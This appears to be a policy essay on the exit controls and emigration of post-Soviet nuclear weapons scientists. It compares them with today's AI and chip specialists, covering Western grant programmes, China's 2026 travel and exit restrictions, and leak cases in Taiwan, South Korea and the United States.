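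After the border opened, some specialists emigrated, mainly to the West and Israel, but very few are known to have gone to countries that wanted nuclear weapons. Many others left weapons work for ordinary jobs in Russia, and a surprising number stayed at their institutes without pay. This suggests that the closed border had not been the main thing keeping specialists in the country, since they did not leave in large numbers once it opened.

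### Poor, and almost free to leave

From 1993 Russians no longer needed an exit visa, but a 1996 law still let the government stop people with top-secret knowledge from travelling for five years after they last had access to it, and for up to ten in some cases. Unlike in the 1970s, a refused applicant could now work out when the restriction would end. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a memo from a network of scholars, slightly overstates the change when it says that people who knew about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could now leave for any country they chose.

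Their pay fell below the national average at about the same time. *Закрытые города Урала в период социально-экономических трансформаций российского общества в 1990-е годы* ("Closed Cities of the Urals in the 1990s", Konstantinova 2014) gives an average wage in the closed cities of 278,000 roubles a month in July 1994, about a quarter above the national average. By mid-1995 the cities' specialists earned an average of 348,000 roubles, compared with 480,600 nationally.

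The closed cities' shops lost their appeal too. After the government freed prices, shops in the rest of Russia filled up, and the fence now put shoppers inside it at a disadvantage. Traders needed passes, had to queue at the checkpoint and could not own land in the city, so fewer of them sold there. In the mid-1990s, food and other basics cost 10 to 25 percent more in Lesnoy than in Yekaterinburg, the nearest big city.

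Cities with something to sell abroad did better. Novouralsk began enriching uranium for foreign power stations in 1994, and two years later its average wage was about a third above the national one. The two bomb-design centres depended on the government, which often did not pay. In June 1995 the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee sent a telegram about Arzamas-16 (Sarov) to the secretary of Russia's Security Council. The National Security Archive has published a translation. According to the telegram, the centre had received half of its authorised money and had none left for May salaries, and staff had begun holding rallies. The chairman was asking for money and had reason to make things sound desperate, but conditions were no better the next year.

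Vladimir Nechai, a theoretical physicist, had run the other design centre, at Snezhinsk, for eight years. By the autumn of 1996, his staff had not been paid since about May. His deputy told a British newspaper that the centre had written to the president, the prime minister and parliament and received no reply (Reeves, 1996, *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*). Nechai had taken out bank loans to pay people. On 30 October he killed himself in his office and left a note asking to be buried in the town.

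A later PONARS Eurasia memo attributes his suicide to his inability to pay his staff. Physics Today's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*, from January 1997, quotes a colleague who thought the unpaid workers were "possibly the main reason", but adds that nobody may ever know. The director at Sarov had resigned a few weeks earlier, officially because of ill health, after complaining that the laboratories were falling apart.

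### Out of the laboratory and into the bank

The two design centres still had about three quarters of their 1980s staff, though weapons design was now less than a fifth of their work. Those who left were younger. Bukharin (1999), in *Stewards and Custodians*, writes that they took commercial jobs, presumably in local services, banking and manufacturing. Sarov's warhead factory lost about 30 percent of its workforce in a few years.

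Few people replaced those who left. Researchers under 30 made up 10.4 percent of the staff at Sarov's design institute in 1985 and 0.8 percent in 1994. Institutes had almost stopped hiring, partly to avoid dismissing pensioners who could not live on their pensions, so the decline reflects a lack of recruits as well as departures. Konstantinova cites a survey in which 43 percent of graduates from colleges that trained people for the nuclear industry said they would not work in a closed city under any conditions.

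*Emigration from closed administrative-territorial formations of the nuclear industry in the 1990s* (Konstantinova, 2023) reports that emigration from the nuclear cities was fairly limited. It peaked in 1996 and then fell, and most emigrants were under forty. The peak fits the wage crisis, but it also fits the exit rules, since someone who left secret work in 1991 would have finished a five-year wait in 1996. The timing alone can't show which mattered more.

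An American dissertation, *Proliferation concerns in the Russian closed nuclear weapons complex cities* (2004), compared migration in 33 Russian regions, six of which contained the ten nuclear cities. It found no significant difference in migration between regions with and without a nuclear city. More people left regions with higher incomes, and the dissertation concludes that raising the pay of closed-city residents might encourage them to leave. This is plausible, because moving costs money. But the nuclear city of Snezhinsk had 46,000 people in a region of several million, so regional figures mostly describe people who had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

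### Western money for weapons scientists

Western governments worried that impoverished bomb designers might sell their skills, so in 1992 they agreed with Russia to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, in areas such as reactor safety and pollution detection, and foreign governments paid for the ones they chose.

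The centre paid each scientist directly, which kept the money away from the atomic ministry and the laboratory directors. By early 1997 it had received $140 million from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Sweden. The money reached about 15,000 of the 60,000 scientists who had worked on Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. That comes to at most $9,300 each for the whole period, before deducting equipment and overheads. At Snezhinsk, the centre was paying 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists.

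The US National Research Council reviewed the centre and judged it "successful and effective" at reducing the incentive to sell weapons knowledge. Its former director, Schweitzer, was less comfortable with some of the results. His *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) describes Obninsk, an open town of nuclear institutes, where many researchers had become "addicted to western grants". The centre's founders had expected the Russian economy to provide other jobs within a reasonable time, but it had not.

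The grants also missed many people. Bukharin counts about 7,000 leading researchers from the nuclear complex in ISTC projects in 1998, but the money went mainly to senior scientists. Younger specialists, engineers and factory workers got less, although a skilled machinist might have been very useful to a foreign weapons programme.

The United States started the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 1998 to create civilian jobs in the closed cities, where the Russian government planned to cut the defence workforce from about 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005. The initiative received $15 million from American assistance programmes in 1999, but Congress then halved its funding to $7.5 million, a little over $200 for each job to be cut. Russia at first allowed work in only a few of the cities. In 2001 the GAO, the congressional auditors, found that about 70 percent of the money spent so far had stayed in the United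 States, mostly at the national laboratories that ran the projects.

In 1998 the Russian government tried to help the nuclear cities by letting them keep their tax revenues. Sokova reports that this did not make them self-sufficient and led to accusations that local officials took kickbacks from outside firms. Private investment helped a little. For example, the American chip company Intel opened a software and chip-design centre in Sarov (*Leftover nuclear nightmares*, Dawn, 2001).

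In 2007 the GAO reviewed a related American programme that paid weapons scientists through joint projects with companies. More than half of the scientists in the projects it checked had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at several institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. The programme might count as a success if the aim was to stop people going to Iran, but it was working against any aim of reducing the number of people who could build weapons. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

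### What did the specialists say they would do?

The best-known figures on the nuclear cities come from *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who studied migration, could enter places that were still closed to Western scholars. His team surveyed specialists in five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev.

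| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Said living or economic conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Six percent of the experts were interested in moving "any place at all", and one said he would be "working, not robbing or killing". Among the missile specialists, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military industry, though that could have meant an American company as well as a North Korean one.

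The Carnegie Endowment took the results as a sign that many specialists might sell their services, and blamed poverty. But poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuclear specialists were twice as likely as the missile specialists to need a second job, yet much less likely to want to leave. Perhaps they expected officials to refuse them, had grown attached to their towns, or were more guarded in answering the survey. The missile towns had always been more open than the nuclear towns. The two groups may also have answered slightly different questions, one about working abroad and the other about emigrating.

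People were probably less poor than their salaries suggest. Schweitzer, who studied Snezhinsk and two other nuclear towns in the late 1990s, wondered how scientists on less than $100 a month could afford cars. Some of the money must have come from second jobs.

Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. About one in five said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). The atomic ministry refused them access to its institutes, so their sample included nobody at the Sarov or Snezhinsk design centres.

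Half of the scientists had received a Western grant. Of these recipients, 12 percent said they would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of those who had applied without success or never applied. The US State Department had paid for the survey to find out whether the grant programs worked. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball concluded that "the programs work".

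Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 13-point gap between groups of roughly 300 people each. The margin of error on the gap would be about six points for a simple random sample, and somewhat more for one drawn from only twenty institutes. But the scientists who received grants differed from the others beforehand. They were good enough to win a grant, probably knew people in the West, and wanted to work with them, while someone who preferred to deal with Iran had less reason to apply.

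A made-up example shows how far this could go. Suppose grants have no effect at all, and that 4 percent of scientists with good Western contacts would consider a job in one of the four countries, against 36 percent of everyone else. If three quarters of the grant holders have such contacts, and a third of the others, then

¾ × 4% + ¼ × 36% = 12%, and ⅓ × 4% + ⅔ × 36% ≈ 25%.

This example matches the survey's figures even though it assumes the grants did nothing. The real differences between the groups may have been smaller, in which case the grants could explain part of the gap. Grant holders were also less likely to consider leaving than scientists who had only Russian grants. This is better evidence for Ball's conclusion because both groups had won something, but it still doesn't account for which scientists had friends in the West. Nobody held a lottery among qualified applicants, which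 would have settled whether the grants made scientists less likely to consider leaving.

Another possible explanation is that scientists living on American money did not want to admit in an American-funded survey that they might go to Iran.

Scientists who would consider a job abroad may also never take one. They need an offer, a passport and a family willing to live somewhere like Pyongyang, and they may have to get past the security police. Tikhonov found that 14 percent of those he surveyed wanted to work abroad. If the same share of the 2,000 people the CIA thought could design a nuclear weapon had left, about 280 designers would have gone. Nobody has found nearly that many. Surveys can also understate the risk, since a person who rejects a hypothetical job may accept a real one with a salary.

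Ball and Gerber found that scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than those who hadn't. Most of the scientists also approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so exit rules may have had more support among the people they restricted than the Soviet record suggests.

### Who actually went?

In 1992 a large group of missile specialists from Miass boarded a plane in Moscow for Pyongyang, but officials took them off at the last minute. Some had apparently already visited North Korea to look at the working and living conditions. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, who wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's report, knew of no other attempt by a large group and no firm evidence that individuals had gone to countries like North Korea.

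The Miass case is good evidence that poverty could drive specialists to seek work in North Korea, and that officials were still monitoring the airport. It doesn't show that North Korea got nothing, because drawings, parts or a few less conspicuous travellers may have got through. Years later, North Korea tested a missile that many Western analysts believe derives from the R-27, a submarine missile designed at Miass.

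The Iranian case is harder to judge. Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for decades at the Snezhinsk design institute and later in Iran. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert, who was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, had helped the country develop a system for setting off high explosives and instruments for measuring the result. An implosion bomb needs both. The agency did not name the expert, but news reports identified him as Danilenko. *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) reports that he denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said that his work at Snezhinsk had not been connected to nuclear weapons.

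Danilenko's speciality was making tiny diamonds with explosives, and this was the official purpose of his work in Iran. A shock wave squeezes carbon into diamond much as the explosives in a nuclear bomb squeeze plutonium. He could, in good faith, have taught Iranian engineers to make diamonds and still have taught them something they could use in a weapon. The public evidence doesn't settle what he knew about their plans. If the allegation is right, it suggests that a wait of five or ten years would have given little protection, because knowledge of the physics of explosions doesn't go out of date.

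Some scientists offered their services and were not hired. Igor Domaradsky, who had directed a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that, desperate for work in March 1992, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he tried the president of Kalmykia, a region of southern Russia. He reportedly got no response. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, tells his story and cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the secret biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of wanting such weapons.

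Pikayev said in 2001 that many scientists had left the closed cities for the West and Israel. Physics Today had also listed the Middle East and China as destinations, without giving numbers or a source. Pikayev's version fits the rest of the evidence better. It is also plausible, because a good physicist who could get a job in California had little reason to prefer one in Pyongyang. Open Western labour markets may therefore have done as much as the grants to keep specialists away from weapons programmes.

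Specialists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating, by telephone, fax and, increasingly, computer, or by teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training foreigners at institutes in Russia and other former Soviet states. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. Surveys about willingness to emigrate would not have identified the professors who taught it.

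### Treason cases against scientists

The controls later tightened again. Tikhonov had surveyed five closed cities only a few years before 2004, but the FSB, the security police, became less tolerant of research on them. *Researchers accused of working for the CIA* (Alimov, 2004) reports that the FSB accused sociologists of espionage that year while they were planning a study of daily life in Ozersk. The authorities later dropped the charges, but the study did not go ahead. Pay in the closed cities also rose considerably under Vladimir Putin, according to Alice Lugen, who wrote a book about them. In an interview for Radio Kraków's *Zamknięte miasta Rosji* ("Russia's Closed Cities"), she added that residents welcome international tension because it brings orders for weapons.

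The best-known recent cases concern hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Between June 2022 and April 2023 the FSB arrested three senior researchers from one institute in Novosibirsk: Anatoly Maslov, Valery Zvegintsev and the director, Aleksandr Shiplyuk. In 2024 a court sentenced Maslov to 14 years for treason. Shiplyuk has since written from prison to propose new sharashkas. The FSB also arrested Dmitry Kolker, a physicist in the same city, and accused him of passing secrets to China. He had terminal pancreatic cancer and died on the second day of his detention.

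Outsiders can't judge whether these men leaked anything, because the trials were secret. In *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time*, written for an opposition think tank, Starost (2026) interviewed five researchers about the cases. One of them, the sociologist Dmitry Dubrovsky, explained that only an expert with FSB clearance can say whether information is secret. The prosecution brings such an expert, and the defence has no way to check that expert's conclusion. A defence lawyer told the BBC that experts sometimes classify near-textbook material as secret.

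Dubrovsky also said that in most cases a First Department had approved the trips, contacts and transfers of information in advance. For years the science ministry had required researchers to publish in foreign journals and work with foreigners. In the 1970s, a Soviet engineer who followed the secrecy rules could usually expect the KGB to leave him alone. If Dubrovsky is right, a Russian scientist can now go to prison even after getting all the required approvals.

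Some of the people Starost spoke to disagreed. A mathematics professor, whom she calls Andrei, thinks most cases in military research are really quarrels over contracts and money. He points to Oleg Kabov, a Novosibirsk physicist whom investigators accused of misusing a grant. A former member of Kabov's laboratory had fallen out with him, left, and gone to work for the local FSB. Andrei doesn't know of anyone without access to secrets who went to prison for treason just for talking to foreigners. Several of the researchers said little had changed for colleagues in civilian fields.

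Treason and espionage cases are rising, well beyond science. By May 2026 Russian courts were sending about two people a day to prison on these charges, according to the human rights group Pervy Otdel ("First Department"). T-invariant's list of persecuted scientists had 94 names, including people the state had only fined or labelled "foreign agents". An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026) describes prosecutions for ordinary work, such as publishing abroad, as routine. Orlova (2026), who runs T-invariant, sees a new model of Russian science in which the state leads, security comes first and only some foreign contacts are welcome.

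A rise in arrests does not show whether more or fewer secrets are leaking. An investigator gets credit for a conviction either way, much as the Lithuanian KGB could justify its budget with a list of unreliable workers.

The effect on colleagues is a little clearer. In May 2023 staff at the hypersonics institute published an open letter defending the three men. They wrote that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for secrets and found none. They said they no longer understood how to do their jobs, since the same work could earn a scientist praise and then a treason charge. They also wrote that the best students were already refusing to work at the institute and that some of its best young researchers were leaving science. The staff had reason to stress the damage, but they also took a risk by signing.

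## Who would count as an AI or chip specialist, and who restricts them now?

The Soviet state could find most of its bomb designers on the staff lists of two institutes. No such list exists for the people who build AI systems and advanced chips, and how many people count as specialists depends on how much knowledge the definition requires. Narrow controls could cover only people who have led the training of a leading AI model or the development of a leading chip process. Broader controls could cover every working AI researcher and chip process engineer, and still broader ones could cover everyone with enough education to learn the work.

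### A few hundred people, or many millions

To train an AI model, a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Nobody publishes a count of the people who have directed this work for a leading model, but the author lists on technical papers are a starting point. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 people named as authors on papers by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people.

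Most of these authors worked on one part of the job, such as preparing data or testing the finished model. If a dozen companies can train a leading model and each has 20 to 100 people who could direct the whole effort, there are between 240 and 1,200 such people. The number of companies is fairly easy to check, but the range for each company is a guess.

A chip process is the sequence of steps that turns a silicon wafer into working chips. Three companies have the most advanced processes for making processors: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. In 2023 TSMC opened a research centre in Hsinchu for more than 7,000 staff, probably few of whom have led the development of an entire process. There may be a few hundred such leaders worldwide, but no published figure supports this estimate.

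One of them is Liang Mong-song, who left TSMC in 2009 and later joined its rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, which then advanced quickly. SMIC also hired many other engineers and bought foreign machines, so it is unclear how much of its progress was due to him.

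Counts of working specialists are a little better. Digital Science, a research-data company, put the number of active AI researchers in China at about 30,000 in 2025. If that is roughly a third of the total, there are about 100,000 worldwide, though a stricter or looser definition of "active" could easily halve or double that figure. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, which is consistent with a group of that size.

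The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that the chip industry directly employed more than two million people in 2021. Most of them assemble, test, design or sell chips. If process engineers make up 10 to 20 percent, there are 200,000 to 400,000 of them, including many who work on older kinds of chip.

Estimates of how many people could learn the work are little more than upper limits. SlashData, a market research firm, counted about 47 million software developers in early 2025, including students and hobbyists. Most of these developers would struggle with the mathematics used in AI. The pool for chips includes physicists, chemists and several kinds of engineer. China alone produced about 3.6 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2020, though many had studied subjects of little use in a chip plant.

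The table compares these estimates with those that American officials made for Soviet nuclear weapons in the early 1990s.

| Group | AI | Chips | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could direct the whole effort | 240 to 1,200 | A few hundred | 100 to 200 |
| Working specialists | About 100,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 | About 2,000 designers, plus 3,000 to 5,000 experts in bomb materials |
| Could learn the work | Up to tens of millions | Several million | No estimate |

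There may be about as many leading AI and chip specialists as there were leaders in the Soviet bomb programme, or several times as many. There are far more working specialists, with roughly 50 AI researchers for every Soviet bomb designer. The KGB in Lithuania was already stretched watching far fewer people.

### AI researchers compared with bomb designers

The leading AI companies cluster in a few places, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Beijing and Hangzhou, much as Soviet bomb designers were concentrated at Sarov and Snezhinsk. But the AI hubs are large, open cities in countries with rival governments, and a researcher who leaves one company can often find another employer nearby, which a Soviet bomb designer could not do.

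Much of the knowledge is also public. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a public 2017 paper. DeepSeek has published its methods and the weights of its models. American companies have become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training details. A newcomer can therefore learn the basics from free papers and code, but not every leading company's latest methods.

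AI researchers need expensive equipment. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 advanced Nvidia chips. It reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for the full training, equivalent to running all the chips for about 57 days. Newer models need much more. But companies can buy these chips commercially or rent them over the internet, whereas Soviet weapons designers had no such access to plutonium. An AI researcher who changes jobs can also use another company's machines.

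New AI researchers also seem to learn quickly. More than half of the DeepSeek authors in the Hoover study had never studied or worked outside China. A country that loses some of its experts can therefore train others if it has good universities and enough computing power. The judgement to direct a very expensive training run may take much longer to develop, because few people get the chance to practise.

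Bomb design may have been easier to learn than the secrecy around it suggested. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years, though they did not have to make plutonium or build anything. A country that wanted a bomb may have found it easier to replace its designers than its plutonium plants.

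### Chip engineers depend on their plants

Process engineers are closer to the staff of a plutonium plant than to bomb designers. The most advanced ones work at a few sites, including Hsinchu and Tainan in Taiwan, several cities near Seoul, and Hillsboro in Oregon. An engineer who leaves needs a similar plant to continue the work elsewhere, and a leading plant costs many billions of dollars.

Companies publish papers about the transistors they make, but keep the recipes secret. An advanced process has more than a thousand steps, and engineers do not always know which details matter. Intel therefore adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly" and matched each new plant to the original's equipment and methods as closely as possible, even where a difference seemed harmless. Intel needed this policy even though it had all its own documents, so an engineer who leaves with copied files can take only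 part of what a rival needs.

The rarest chipmaking machine is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which uses light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these scanners, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China.

China has tried to get round this by hiring people. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype chipmaking machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Some recruits worked under false names and carried matching identity cards. The machine produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. If the report is accurate, a few experts can save a country years, but they still need suppliers of mirrors, lasers and precision parts. The false names are also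 closer to Soviet practice than anything known about the AI companies.

Training replacements takes time because engineers learn in the plant. TSMC sent several hundred American recruits to Taiwan, many for a year or more, before its first factory in Arizona opened. In 2023 it postponed production there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people experienced in installing the equipment. TSMC was training already qualified engineers and technicians in a working plant, and a country without such a plant would need longer.

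Restricting an experienced process engineer probably delays a rival more than restricting a typical AI researcher does, because the engineer's knowledge is harder to get from papers and takes longer to replace. Equipment matters too, as it did at Zelenograd.

### AI systems that do research

All these counts leave out the AI systems that now do some of the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed without help 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That estimate was for October, up from 23 percent in March.

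The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The 46 percent figure covers only tasks of one length that staff chose to give the agents, so it does not mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. Someone still has to decide what to study and check the results.

The change still makes it harder to define a specialist. A company with good agents can do the same work with fewer people, which makes those who remain more important. Agents also help people with less training do work that used to require an expert, so some of the 47 million developers may now be closer to working researchers than their education suggests. Soviet officials could assume that a scientist's knowledge would stay in Sarov if he did, but an AI system's research skill is stored in its weights,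 which someone can copy to another data centre.

Chip plants have probably changed less. An AI system can analyse measurements and suggest settings, but people still install the machines and repair them.

### Travel approval for Chinese AI staff

China has gone furthest in restricting where AI specialists may go. It already limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and in 2026 it reportedly extended these limits to private AI companies.

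Most of what is known about China's travel restrictions on AI specialists comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people. Its report of 26 May, the opening of which appears as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), says that people at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need the authorities' approval to travel abroad if they do advanced AI work and officials consider them strategically important.

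The full report, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), adds that officials had informed a mix of founders, researchers and executives about the curbs. They chose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were on the list or which jobs might be added. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

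Officials seem to have tightened the rules in stages. Some engineers at private companies already had to report foreign trips, though they did not always need permission. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned such trips.

Leading researchers also had to hand their passports to their employers under an informal system that began at DeepSeek early in 2026, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) credits the DeepSeek claim to The Information, a technology news site that seems to be the original source. The many articles on these travel limits therefore rest on a few original reports and should not count as separate confirmations.

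The reports are still believable because they agree with one another and China has long treated other groups this way. But the Chinese government has not published a rule requiring AI staff at private companies to get approval, so outsiders do not know who decides, how often they refuse, or whether someone can appeal.

### The founders of Manus

Two Chinese founders started the AI company Manus in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Prior writes that they moved partly to avoid American investment restrictions and reach foreign customers. In December 2025 the American company Meta tried to buy Manus for $2 billion.

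In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls. ThePrint, citing the *Financial Times*, says the ban covered two of the co-founders and applied while officials investigated the company's sale. The government blocked the sale in April.

Moving Manus's headquarters abroad did not put its founders beyond the Chinese authorities' control. They were Chinese citizens, and the authorities could hold them once they were in China. Their value to Meta presumably also gave officials some leverage over the sale. According to Bloomberg's sources, the wider travel limits were not necessarily a response to Manus, although the limits and the hold on the founders both served to prevent technology from leaking abroad.

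### What the published exit rules allow

Unlike the approval requirement, China's new exit rules are public. Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841 in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. An English translation appears in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

Article 4, the provision that matters most to engineers, lets the commerce ministry and other national departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving China. The citizen must have violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that "may endanger" the security of the country's industry or technology. Officials do not have to show that any damage occurred.

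Two other grounds in the same article carry bans of six months to three years, but the technology ground has no stated time limit, much like Soviet exit refusals before 1991.

Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it. They can skip this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that someone might then learn of a ban only at the airport.

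Press summaries have made the power sound broader than it is. Prior writes that officials can stop engineers whose expertise threatens industrial or technological security, but the order also requires a violation. CISTEC reads the order broadly too, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on people who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific law such as export control. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly. They write that the order creates no new system of exit approval, and that officials may not bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

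The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan. But the article also covers "other regulations" besides those on exports and technology trade, and officials decide what may endanger security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will understand how the government uses this power only once there are cases. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control services, had found neither detailed rules nor a reported case by 6 November. The Manus bans came months before the order took effect, so they are not examples of its use.

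If Song and Guan are right, the order cannot be the basis for the travel limits at Alibaba and DeepSeek, because those limits apply to people who are considered important, and nobody has suggested that they all broke export rules. Song and Guan also distinguish between a formal ban, which border officers enforce, and an employer's internal rules on travel approval and the safekeeping of passports. The two differ in law, but the difference may not matter much to a researcher whose employer holds their passport.

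The order could reach more AI engineers if China adopts the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. A company could still let foreigners use a model online through an application programming interface (API), without giving them a copy. But an engineer who took a restricted technology abroad without permission could break the export rules and then face an exit ban.

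Engineers may find it hard to know when they are at risk. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They single out moves by a core team and employees who join a foreign competitor. They also recommend that important technical staff check in advance whether their work is controlled, and keep a record of the check.

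The Associated Press quotes China's internet regulator as saying that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). This is true of the text of Article 4, but it gives little reassurance to an AI engineer who does not know whether he is on an unpublished list.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now also covered spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips abroad, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had already told several specialists about the change. Officials reportedly planned to add more people to the list over time.

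According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the measures did not stop every listed specialist and family from travelling, and Bloomberg did not know whether the rule applied to all the families. Some shorter summaries leave out both points.

Article 4 does not provide for bans on relatives who have done nothing wrong, so this requirement also seems to rest on something unpublished. Its purpose is obvious, since a specialist is less likely to stay abroad if his children are at home. Lezina compared Soviet clearance rules to hostage-taking for a similar reason. The Chinese measure, as reported, is milder because officials may approve the trip, but how much milder is unclear without refusal rates.

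### Rules in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

Taiwan also restricts travel, though only to mainland China. Under a law amended in 2022, people who work on "national core key technologies" with enough government funding need official approval to go there, as do people who left such work within the past three years. Working at TSMC does not by itself bring an engineer under the law, because the restriction depends on government funding.

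Hamamoto concludes that only China controls the departure of people who hold technology, but he compares it only with Japan and the United States. Taiwan's law is a counterexample, although it is much narrower than the Chinese controls.

Taiwan relies more on punishing leaks. Since 2022, people who pass core technologies to foreign powers have risked 5 to 12 years in prison. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's newest process. The main suspect had moved from TSMC to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker, and prosecutors said former colleagues let him photograph confidential files. He did not need to leave Taiwan, so a travel ban would not have stopped him.

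South Korea restricts specialists through contracts as well as criminal law. Under a law that took effect in 2022, companies with strategic technologies can designate specialists, with their consent, and agree with them on limits to moving to foreign competitors. If a company suspects a leak, it can ask the government for the specialist's travel records. Sending a national core technology abroad carries a prison sentence of at least three years.

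These penalties have not stopped Chinese companies from recruiting Korean engineers. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese rival. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, leaving no trace on the company's computers. As with Soviet spies, the known cases do not show how many others succeeded or how many engineers turned offers down.

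The United States has no general exit control on AI or chip specialists. Its export rules apply when someone shares the technology. Hamamoto explains that sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or fundamental research.

Under another American rule, from October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who now had to consider whether they could keep their jobs.

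The rule quickly took many Americans out of Chinese plants, but someone committed enough could change citizenship and keep working. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

American companies also have to find leaks after they happen. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him seem to be at work while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

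### Are people leaving earlier?

Bloomberg suggested in May 2026 that the Chinese travel limits might make ambitious engineers choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. There is no evidence so far that this has happened. The controls are too new for their effects to appear in migration figures, and engineers who leave early have no reason to announce that they are avoiding a list they might later be put on.

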